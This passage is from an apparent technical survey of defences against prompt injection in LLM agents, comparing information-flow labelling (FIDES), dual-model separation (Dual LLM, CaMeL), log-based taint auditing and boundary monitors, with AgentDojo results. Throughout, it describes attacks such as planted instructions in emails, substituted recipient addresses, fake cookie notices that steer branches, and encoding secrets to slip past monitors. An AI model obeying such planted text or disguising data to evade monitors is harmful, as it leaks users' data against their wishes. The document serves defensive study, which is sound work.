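3. If the response requests a call to a tool *f*, the loop puts a label ℓ<sub>f</sub> on the decision to make the call and a label ℓ<sub>i</sub> on each argument. In this simple planner they all equal the response's label.
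4. The loop checks the call against the policy. If the call fails, the loop does not make it. In the tests, the model received a notice of the refusal and could try something else.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the label ℓ<sub>f</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> ⊔ (the labels of all stored data that *f* may read). Any stored data that *f* may write gets the same label.
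6. The result goes back to the planner as a new labelled message.

The result's label includes the arguments' labels as well as ℓ<sub>f</sub> because arguments can affect what a tool returns. Even if a company database holds only accurate records, a stranger whose email supplies the search term chooses which records the agent sees. The rule also counts everything a tool *may* read, because the loop has no record of what the tool actually read.

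A tool result can carry a separate label on each field, so an email's authenticated sender address can be marked trusted and its body untrusted. These separate labels are lost when the planner appends the whole email to its history, but FIDES can keep restricted fields out of the history by hiding them in variables.

In the earlier case, Alex asks the agent to deal with unanswered mail. Alex's request is trusted and anyone may read it. Priya's preview of the sales figures has the label (untrusted, {Alex, Priya}), and the history takes on that label when the preview arrives. Marco's question, which arrives next, is labeled (untrusted, {Alex, Marco}). The history's readers are now {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the model's draft reply to Marco gets the label (untrusted, {Alex}). If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the readers would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex,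 Marco}.

### Two rules for tool calls

The check in step 4 can use the two basic rules for sinks, which take this form with the loop's labels:

- **The trust rule:** the integrity part of ℓ<sub>f</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> must be "trusted".
- **The reader rule:** if R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set of permitted readers on the data going out, then R ⊆ S.

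A policy can demand both or settle for either. The choice matters in ordinary cases:

| Message to Marco | Label on the call | Trust rule | Reader rule | If both must hold | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply drafted after reading both emails | untrusted, {Alex} | fails | fails | blocked | blocked |
| The same, but Priya had copied Marco | untrusted, {Alex, Marco} | fails | holds | blocked | allowed |
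| Alex tells the agent to forward Priya's preview, and the company counts her mail as trusted | trusted, {Alex, Priya} | holds | fails | blocked | allowed |
| Alex dictates the message | trusted, everyone | holds | holds | allowed | allowed |

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel takes the "either" form, except that it prompts the user in cases the table marks "blocked". The prompt lists the people who would gain access.

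The "either" policy is a form of robust declassification. A call declassifies data only if it sends the data to somebody who may not yet read it, so the reader rule fails. The policy then allows the call only if the trust rule holds, meaning that no untrusted text has influenced the release. If untrusted text has influenced the call, the reader rule must hold, so every recipient could already read the data. An attacker can therefore still steer the agent but cannot make it declassify anything. The compilers in the previous section applied much the same test when they allowed declassification only where both the data and the program counter were trusted. The test must also cover the arguments' labels. If it covered only the decision to send, an attacker could not trigger a release but could still influence its content.

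A model can release data by mistake even in a trusted context, though Costa and colleagues say that one can assume such a release is intentional. Suppose the company counts all internal mail as trusted, including Marco's question. Alex asks the agent only to deal with the unanswered mail, the model puts the sales figures in its reply, and the "either" policy allows the reply. No attacker was involved, so the release is robust in the formal sense, but Alex never asked for it. Only the reader rule would block this reply, and the "either" policy applies that rule only when the context is untrusted.

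The "either" policy also makes sense only for tools that send data. If a tool deletes files, the runtime needs to apply the trust rule alone, because a list of permitted readers has no bearing on whether to delete a file.

FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats the final reply to the user as harmless. But a reply can leak data if the application displaying it loads an image from an address the model wrote. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels. The loop can also run its check on every action the planner picks, including replies.

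### What an agent reveals by doing nothing

In an explicit flow, a program copies a secret, or something computed from it, into a public place. In an implicit flow, the secret affects which instructions run. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, use this program, in which *h* is secret and *l* is public:

```
h := h mod 2
l := 0
if h = 1 then l := 1 else skip
```

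At the end, *l* equals the last bit of *h*. A monitor that runs alongside the program and labels the program counter detects the write to *l* when *h* is 1. When *h* is 0, the program skips the assignment and the monitor has nothing to check, but anyone who reads *l* sees 0 and learns the bit. To prevent this leak at run time, the monitor has to treat everything after the branch as secret, which causes label creep. A compiler avoids this because it examines both branches, including the one a given run doesn't take.

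In FIDES, the label ℓ<sub>f</sub>, like the program counter's label, records what influenced the decision to call a tool. But no label records a call that the agent decided not to make. Suppose an agent reads a private note and has to write "done" in a public status file if the note says that a deal is signed. Writing to the file makes it private, but if the deal is off, the agent writes nothing and the file stays public. A later session with an empty context publishes the file if its label allows. Readers who see the old text can then work out that the deal is off.

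FIDES is designed for explicit secrecy, a property weaker than noninterference that permits such leaks. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues devised it in *Explicit Secrecy* to describe what ordinary taint trackers achieve. These trackers ignore control flow because it is hard to track, but they have still found many real bugs. Costa and colleagues define the property for an agent over the datastore that its tools read and write. It requires that the same tool calls, replayed on different secrets, leave the same public data. Formally, let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be two starting datastores with the same public data. Run the agent from d<sub>1</sub>, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls it makes. Then *g*(d<sub>1</sub>) and *g*(d<sub>2</sub>) must also have the same public data.

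The agent might have made different calls from d<sub>2</sub>, and the definition does not limit what an observer learns from that. It also leaves out timing and the size of network packets, and it assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. The replay keeps each call's arguments fixed, even an argument that the model copied from a private file, so posting that text in public would satisfy the definition. The loop itself is stricter than the definition, because the copied text carries a private label and the reader rule blocks the post.

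Noninterference would close these gaps, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would in effect ban every tool that can write public data once any tool might have read private data. Their compromise seems reasonable for an agent that leaks by accident, but less so for one under attack. Schoepe and colleagues note that ignoring implicit flows is unsound, especially for malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. Someone who plants instructions in an agent's context is in a similar position, because those instructions become part of the agent's program.

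### Why the output inherits every label

Step 2 of the loop labels the model's response with the join of all its inputs' labels. For an ordinary operation such as addition, a programmer can write down how the output depends on each input, but a language model has no such rule. Its attention mechanism lets every input token influence every output token, and its behaviour comes from training instead of a specification. One sentence in a long document might decide the whole response or have no effect on it. If the runtime wrongly treated the sentence as having no effect, it would endorse an attacker's text.

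The join avoids that mistake, but the history's label never becomes less restrictive within a session. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, a simple planner's success rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% once the loop enforced its policies. Much of this restriction is unnecessary, because the model often doesn't need some of the documents it has read. Researchers have tried several ways to identify which inputs mattered, and these methods differ most in what happens when they are wrong.

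### Answering again from fewer documents

Siddiqui and colleagues guess which documents mattered and then make the guess safe by running the model again. Suppose a user asks how many people live in New York City. The search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives around 8 million. The model reads both and writes an answer, *y*. The system then measures how probable *y* would have been if the model had seen only the trusted page. It uses perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text low probability, and accepts the smaller set of documents if

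perplexity(*y* | trusted documents) − perplexity(*y* | all documents) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. If the test succeeds, the system discards *y*, runs the model on the trusted page alone, and returns the new answer with the label "trusted". With more than two labels, it works down the lattice and tests the set of documents that each lower label permits.

The second run makes the method safe. If the guess was wrong or an attacker manipulated it, the new answer may be poor, but the model wrote it without seeing the untrusted page. Siddiqui and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level. A little information can still get through, because the choice between the two answers depends on all the documents. If the documents are secret rather than untrusted, an observer who sees which label came back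 may learn a little about their contents.

They tested the method on Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, each question had 14 documents about invented people, each with its own label, which gives about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right set of least restrictive labels for 86% of the questions. On questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, a less restrictive label was possible in 647 of 3,465 cases. The smaller model found it in 57% of those and the larger in 39%. In a small set of agent conversations, a less restrictive label was possible in 20, and the two models found it in 17 and 19. Asking the model which documents had mattered worked in 9 and 16 of those conversations, and rarely worked in the 14-document test.

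The results depend heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets. If each document has its own label, the number of extra model calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents, but with only "trusted" and "untrusted" labels there is just one smaller set to test. An attacker can add distracting text that changes the first answer so much that the trusted documents no longer support it. The answer then stays labeled untrusted, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

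The method cannot help when the task requires reading the untrusted document, as when Alex's agent has to answer Sofia's issue. But it does give trusted people a simple way to endorse information. If an untrusted page recommends a command and the IT department confirms it in a message, the system can answer from that message alone and label the answer trusted. The IT department makes the endorsement, so the model doesn't need any power to lower labels.

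### Inferring influence from the log

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which checks whether untrusted data influenced an agent's actions after the agent has acted. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and stores the origin of any text the agent saves to memory, so it can connect a saved note with an email sent days later. For each sensitive call, it first looks for copied content by checking for a random marker that it had appended to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning in the text as a whole, and finally for similar meaning in parts of the source. If it finds nothing, it gives a language model two versions of the history, one with the source replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint treats a "no" as evidence of an implicit flow.

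Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of its 13 misses involved text that no longer resembled the source after repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's decision without leaving clear traces in the call. Most false alarms came from outputs that only shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. The audit added about a quarter of a second per step.

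The NeuroTaint paper reports much worse results for FIDES, which found 108 flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms are plausible because the join marks everything that follows an untrusted input. The misses are less plausible because, under the rules above, every call after an untrusted search result is untrusted, so a faithful context label cannot miss an influence within a session. It can miss one between sessions if the runtime doesn't save labels with stored data. The version of FIDES in the comparison flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses and looks more like a fault in the setup than a property of the method. NeuroTaint's own results may also be flattering. Its setup required a similarity of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60 for its "safe-control policies". If these were the policies for the harmless scenarios, the stricter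 threshold would have suppressed false alarms in the cases where they could occur.

The share of flows it found dropped to 55% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent. Part of the drop occurred because the stronger model refused to act on the planted text. The benchmark still counted a flow in those cases, although there was none to find.

NeuroTaint is an auditing tool, and a runtime should not use the same technique to lower labels during a run. A missed flow in an audit leaves an incident unexplained, but in a live policy check it would let the attack through. Missing 13 flows out of 200 would mean treating about one tainted action in fifteen as clean. An attacker could also look for wording that survives the model's paraphrasing but escapes the similarity tests, or write text aimed at the model that does the final comparison, since that model reads the original history.

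### Recovering labels at the edge of the system

*Kairos* uses no labels inside the agent. It runs an unmodified agent in a virtual machine and monitors the files and network requests that cross the boundary. Because it has no access to the model's context, it keeps a list of all values from trusted sources, such as addresses in the user's task. When the agent tries to act, the values that steer the action, such as the recipient or the command, must match entries on that list, though differences in capitalization and spacing are ignored. The agent cannot add to the list by writing anything. *Kairos* also records pieces of text from sensitive sources and searches outgoing data for them.

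The monitor allows the action if the values match and the recipient is cleared for the data, and refuses it if an explicit rule forbids it. It defers every other action, holding it back while the agent continues with a temporary copy of the files or a stand-in reply. Suppose a coding agent follows an attacker's guide and tries to install a script that runs at every commit. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the monitor defers the installation and the agent continues with a temporary copy of the files. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, and the monitor blocks the transfer. A separate decision-maker, which can be a person but was a language model in the tests, then has good evidence for discarding the script.

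On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with the monitor and 47.0% of the time without a defence. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with the monitor, about as many as without it. The benchmark's simulated tools have no real system boundary, so an adapter translated their calls into events for the monitor. The results are therefore more a test of the policy than of the isolation.

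When the researchers removed the decision-maker and refused every deferred action, the attack rate stayed about the same but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Matching values therefore provided most of the security, while half the usefulness depended on the decision-maker, a language model that endorses and declassifies data after reading text the attacker may have written. It can rule only on deferred actions and cannot override an explicit refusal. Even so, when an attacking model rewrote its injections over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the decision-maker mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

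Matching can also fail before any decision-maker is involved. If the agent rewrites a trusted address in another form, the monitor can no longer match it and defers a legitimate action, which is inconvenient but safe. If the agent encodes a secret, the monitor can miss the match and let the secret out. The authorization rules therefore depend on an injected agent not deliberately disguising values, but an attacker has a strong incentive to make it do so. An attacker can also name a value that is already on the trusted list, and the monitor cannot distinguish the attacker's value from the trusted one.

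Repeated deferral hurts performance on long tasks. Each approval covers one action and leaves the labels on its values unchanged, so the monitor stops the next action that uses the same untrusted value. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, runs under attack kept 90% of their usefulness when they had to continue past one held action and 62% when they had to continue past two or more. A broader approval could cover later actions that send the same data to the same place, but the monitor would then need to tell reliably whether two values have the same origin, and comparing strings is not a reliable way to do this.

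## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

The methods in the previous section try to limit the consequences after a planner has read untrusted text. Other designs keep the text away from the planner, so its context stays trusted and fewer actions need someone to endorse or declassify data. But most tasks require using the text the agent fetches, so another component has to read it, and the planner has to specify what to do with the text without seeing it.

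### Two models and a controller

The software developer Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores their results in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names. If Alex asks for a summary of the latest email, this happens:

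1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so, without showing the model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display "Your latest email, summarized:" followed by `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the text on Alex's screen.

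An email that contains the instruction "delete all of Alex's mail" can spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that could delete anything. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if the controller can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to trick Alex into pasting private data into a website, or to leak data through a link or an image.

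### Why the arguments need protection too

The CaMeL paper pointed out another gap in the pattern two years later. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and retells the paper's example. Alex asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan every step without reading the notes. But if Sofia can edit the notes and replaces Bob's address with her own, the quarantined model extracts her address, the controller stores it as `$VAR3`, and the privileged model orders the document sent to `$VAR3`. Sofia can do this without writing any instructions to the model.

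*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the tools' arguments or the values used to evaluate those conditions. The Dual LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity.

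Sometimes the user's request is enough to keep untrusted text from changing where a message goes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarises a paper that includes the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The planner can set the recipient's address before the agent opens the calendar, so a malicious calendar entry can change the message's content but not its recipient. Bob's address, by contrast, is in the file that Sofia can edit.

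### CaMeL: a program with tagged values

CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the exchange of messages with a program. The planner sees Alex's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python before the agent reads anything. For Bob's document, the plan might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
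address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, Email)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs this program, calling the tools and the quarantined model as the code specifies. Each answer from the quarantined model must match the type specified in the plan. According to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the original paper, the quarantined model may also report that it lacks information it needs. It is not allowed to specify what is missing, because an attacker could use such a message to communicate with the planner.

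The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. It also records which other values each one depends on, including that `address` came from the notes and that the notes determined which document the interpreter fetched. Before each tool call, it runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

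The choice of policy determines which attacks succeed. Willison describes a simple policy that allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. This stops Sofia from substituting her own address. But if Bob is one of Alex's trusted contacts, she can still get the salary list sent to him by changing only the document's name. Aktagon describes a policy that allows the email only if the recipient can already read the attachment, which stops both attacks.

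It also blocks the honest request if Bob does not yet have access to the document. Alex wants to give him access, but the tags don't show whether the notes name the right document and the right address. CaMeL can then ask Alex to confirm. Separating the models has kept the planner trusted, but someone still has to decide whether to allow this release.

CaMeL therefore lets whoever writes the policies relax labels, and lets the user do so in cases the policies don't settle. Its designers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain policies, and that users may start approving everything if they are asked too often. The design also helps privacy, because the planner never sees the tools' results. A company hosting the planner therefore doesn't see them either, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own machine.

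### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the planner

CaMeL's planner fixes its plan before any tool returns a result. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner picks one step at a time, but hides parts of each result from the planner. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label, ℓ, with the conversation history's label, ℓ<sub>h</sub>. If ℓ is at or below ℓ<sub>h</sub> in the label order, the planner sees the field. Otherwise, FIDES stores the field in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

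When the history is trusted, the planner might therefore see an email's authenticated sender and date, but only `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text. The history's label doesn't change. Hiding everything would be equally safe, but the planner would lose trusted information that could help it plan.

The planner can use a variable's name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label just before the call. The decision to call a tool can therefore be trusted even when an argument is untrusted. This was impossible in the simple planner of the previous section, where the decision and the argument both had the history's label. Costa and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires a trusted recipient but lets the message body come from a web search.

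FIDES has two tools for using the contents of a variable. `query_llm` asks a quarantined model a question and stores the answer in another variable, labelled with the join of the labels of everything that went into it. `inspect` shows the contents to the planner and raises the history's label accordingly. If the planner inspects Sofia's text, its history becomes tainted and the policy restricts its later calls. One way to avoid this is to ask a person to endorse the variable first.

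The request about Bob's document goes differently in the three designs:

| | Dual LLM | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the planner works | One step at a time, with variable names | Writes the whole program first | One step at a time, seeing only fields that don't raise the history's label |
| Handling of the notes | Controller stores them; quarantined model extracts the name and address | Interpreter does the same and tags both values | Loop hides them; `query_llm` extracts both values as untrusted variables |
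| Sofia adds "also delete Alex's files" | No effect on the plan | No effect on the plan | No effect unless the planner inspects the notes; the policy then checks the call |
| Sofia substitutes her own address | She gets the document | A policy on recipients or readers stops it | Depends on whether the policy checks the recipient's label |
| Bob doesn't yet have access | Bob gets the document | The reader policy stops it and asks Alex | The policy that would stop Sofia also stops this |

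The FIDES entry for Sofia's address needs some explanation. The email policy that Costa and colleagues used in their tests allows a call if the recipients are allowed to read the data. If they aren't, it still allows the call when the decision to make it was trusted, regardless of the labels on the arguments. Sofia isn't allowed to read the document, but the decision to send it came from Alex's request, so this policy would let the agent send it to her. Requiring a trusted recipient would stop that. The earlier "either" rule avoids the problem by also checking the arguments' labels. No attack in the AgentDojo tests succeeded through this gap, but those attacks mostly try to make the agent perform an extra action rather than corrupt a value it was already going to use.

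### Releasing a few bits

Sometimes the planner has to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose a step. FIDES lets it learn only a little. The planner asks `query_llm` a question and specifies the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Constrained decoding, a technique that stops a model from producing any text outside a given format, enforces that form. FIDES then adds the answer's type to its label. The types form their own order by how much information they can hold:

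yes/no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text

An answer can therefore have the label "untrusted, public, yes/no", and a policy may accept it for a consequential action that untrusted free text could never trigger. This is a bounded form of endorsement or, when the data is secret, of declassification. The policy's author decides in advance that a given tool may use a short answer derived from untrusted text.

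An answer with *n* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so *k* such answers carry at most *k* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Twenty answers with four options each have 4<sup>20</sup> = 2<sup>40</sup> possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so they carry at most 40 bits, and fewer if some answers are predictable. The limit still holds if the planner chooses each question based on earlier answers, provided that nothing else about the hidden text influences the choice.

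The runtime has to count every outcome the planner can observe. If a query can also fail, four options become five outcomes, and the limit over twenty queries rises from 40 bits to about 46. The type label cannot keep this count, because joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so the history has the same label after twenty answers as after one. Enforcing a total of 40 bits requires a separate counter, which has to continue across sessions if the agent may read the same data again.

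Forty bits are enough to leak any 12-digit number, such as an account number. They leave much less room for prompt injection, because the planner sees only options it wrote itself, and an attacker cannot add text to them. Short free text is riskier because it can carry more data and can spell out an instruction. The paper on design patterns suggests that a coding agent could read untrusted documentation as a list of functions whose names have at most 30 characters. A 30-character name made of lower-case letters, digits and underscores can carry about 156 bits. Willison doubts that this design is safe, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, after a command that deletes files.

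Even one untrusted bit can decide an important action. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to look up a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4. The planner needs only a yes or no, but the answer depends on reviews that strangers can write. A falsely high rating gets the hotel booked without any injected instruction. Costa and colleagues reasonably argue that a yes/no value alone is unlikely to cause a prompt injection, but the value can still be false. Limiting how much information reaches the planner limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but not the harm from the worst one. A policy could therefore reasonably accept an untrusted yes or no for filing an email, but not for making a payment.

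CaMeL has the same weakness wherever its program contains a condition. Foerster and colleagues call the attack branch steering and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans include a step that closes any cookie notice on a web page. An attacker puts a fake notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined vision model reports a cookie notice there, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Every action is part of the plan, and a policy on the click would hardly help, since the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

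### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether one fixed sequence of actions can solve them whatever the stored data is. Let *A*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, excluding queries to the model, that solve the task when the stored data is *d*. A task is data-independent if the same sequence belongs to *A*(*d*) for every possible *d*, and data-dependent otherwise.

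Three requests about the same mailbox illustrate this. To forward the top three emails to a colleague, the agent fetches them and passes on the variable that holds them, so no model needs to read them. To send a summary, it needs a quarantined model to read the emails, but the steps are still fixed. If the user asks it to look for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one, the right steps depend on what the emails say. FIDES can handle this by asking a yes/no question, inspecting the answer and having the quarantined model extract the event's details into a variable. The yes/no limit doesn't apply to those details, so an attacker can still choose the date and the guests.

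CaMeL's planner can write the same condition into its program as an "if" statement. So a plan written in advance can handle a data-dependent task if the planner can foresee the possibilities. Neither design can safely carry out "do whatever this email says", because the email specifies the actions. Alex's request to deal with the open issues on GitHub is close to this. A menu of permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, makes some of these tasks possible, but only if it includes the actions they need.

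Planning for possibilities in advance can take a lot of code. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Their own plans for operating a computer averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run didn't use. Even so, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

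Costa and colleagues classify 26 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as needing no model to read untrusted text, 51 as needing a quarantined model, and 20 as data-dependent. The data-dependent tasks include 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the policy is right to stop those.

One data-dependent task succeeded in an unexpected way. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner received the trusted amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, though the decision may not have been a good one.

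### When one agent gives orders to another

These designs assume that the planner's instructions come from the user, but in a multi-agent system they may come from another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running on GPT-5.2 and protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted a request in the database to send the data to an outside address.

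The first two agents kept the planted text in variables, as intended. The coordinator's program then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted text and added an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Passing the text from one agent to another in effect endorsed it, although nobody had decided to.

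Their repair gives agents two channels. One carries an instruction, which the interpreter prevents from depending on any tool's output. The other carries variables with their tags, which the receiving planner can use by name but cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and 0% with the two channels. These tests used no policies on data, and one might have stopped the email to the attacker even without the repair. But policies help across agents only if the tags survive the transfer, and in the original setup they don't.

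### What the designs cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo was released in 2024, and its current version has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. It pairs each goal with every user task in the same simulated setting, which gives 949 combinations. A program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

The checks for whether an attack succeeded are sometimes wrong. Costa and colleagues found attacks that were counted as successful because the agent had requested a forbidden call, even though the policy had blocked the call. Neither FIDES nor CaMeL tries to prevent attacks that only change the text of a reply, for example by making it recommend a hotel.

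Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The basic planner puts every result straight into its history.

| Setting | GPT-4o, basic, no policy | GPT-4o, basic, policy | GPT-4o, FIDES, policy | o1, basic, no policy | o1, basic, policy | o1, FIDES, policy |
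|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Mean of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

Under the same policy, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, but still far below that of an agent with no policy. The travel tasks showed no such gain. The policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding data helped little, and the models sometimes mishandled the variables. These runs left out constrained decoding, which most of the tasks didn't need, so they test hiding and quarantined queries but not the typed answers described above.

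FIDES needs a policy as well as a way to hide untrusted text from its planner. With GPT-4o and no policy, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, after Costa and colleagues removed misjudged cases. Those 21 were possible because the FIDES planner could still inspect untrusted variables and then act freely. With the policy on, no attacks succeeded against any planner. A planner that could never inspect a variable blocked every attack even without the policy, but it completed fewer tasks.

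*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the FIDES policy on AgentDojo's ordinary GPT-4o agent, which doesn't hide data in variables. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks with both the policy and AgentDojo's built-in defence, and 83.7% with the built-in defence alone. Costa and colleagues also found that a strict policy greatly reduces task completion when the planner reads everything.

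CaMeL's published result is better. Aktagon reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some sources, including *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), give an older figure of 67%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 300 to zero. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it allowed none, while the next-best defence, which removes tools the task doesn't need, allowed eight. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool calling.

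Others who ran CaMeL got similar security but often much lower usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on an earlier set of 629 combinations. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That run used an adapter to connect the released code to the benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. CaMeL's usefulness also depends on how well the tools are documented. Its planner writes code to process tool results without access to them, so the tool descriptions need to specify the format of those results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every description before CaMeL performed reasonably, as its designers had done in their own tests.

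Policies can also make a large difference to how many tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which also identifies leaks in how CaMeL tracks data through conditions, reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. A figure for CaMeL without policies therefore measures only the effect of planning in advance, and gives little indication of how many tasks CaMeL can still complete once the tags restrict anything.

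*CapLite* (2026) found that separation with CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task on small models, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, although only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

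Those stronger models also resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without CaMeL. In the multi-agent version, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model tested. AgentDojo's fixed attacks can therefore no longer measure how much protection separation adds for the newest models, though the benchmark can still measure how much separation hinders them.

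## Trusted code that checks and releases individual values

Bob's address comes from meeting notes that Sofia can edit, so it remains untrusted even if the planner never reads the notes, and a strict policy stops the agent from sending anything to it. Alex could endorse the address by hand, or a small piece of trusted code can check it and endorse it for one use, without trusting the rest of the notes.

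### A file path from a build log

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system of this kind, CXI. A coding agent reads a continuous-integration (CI) log, the record of an automated build and test run, to find out which file failed. The agent needs that one fact, but nothing else in the log should affect what the agent does, because an attacker may be able to put text there.

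CXI's policy classifies every field of every tool call. Protected fields are those that select, authorize or change an effect, such as the tool, the file path, the recipient and the approval state. Text from the log can reach a protected field only through a *typed release*, which works as follows:

1. A model reads the log and proposes a path, such as `src/../src/parser.py`. The proposal is still untrusted.
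2. Trusted code canonicalizes the path, which means rewriting it in a single standard form, here `src/parser.py`.
3. The code validates the result against trusted state, in this case a snapshot of the repository and the policy's limits on paths.
4. If the path passes, the code issues a release that records the value, its type, its source, the code that checked it and the one field it may fill.

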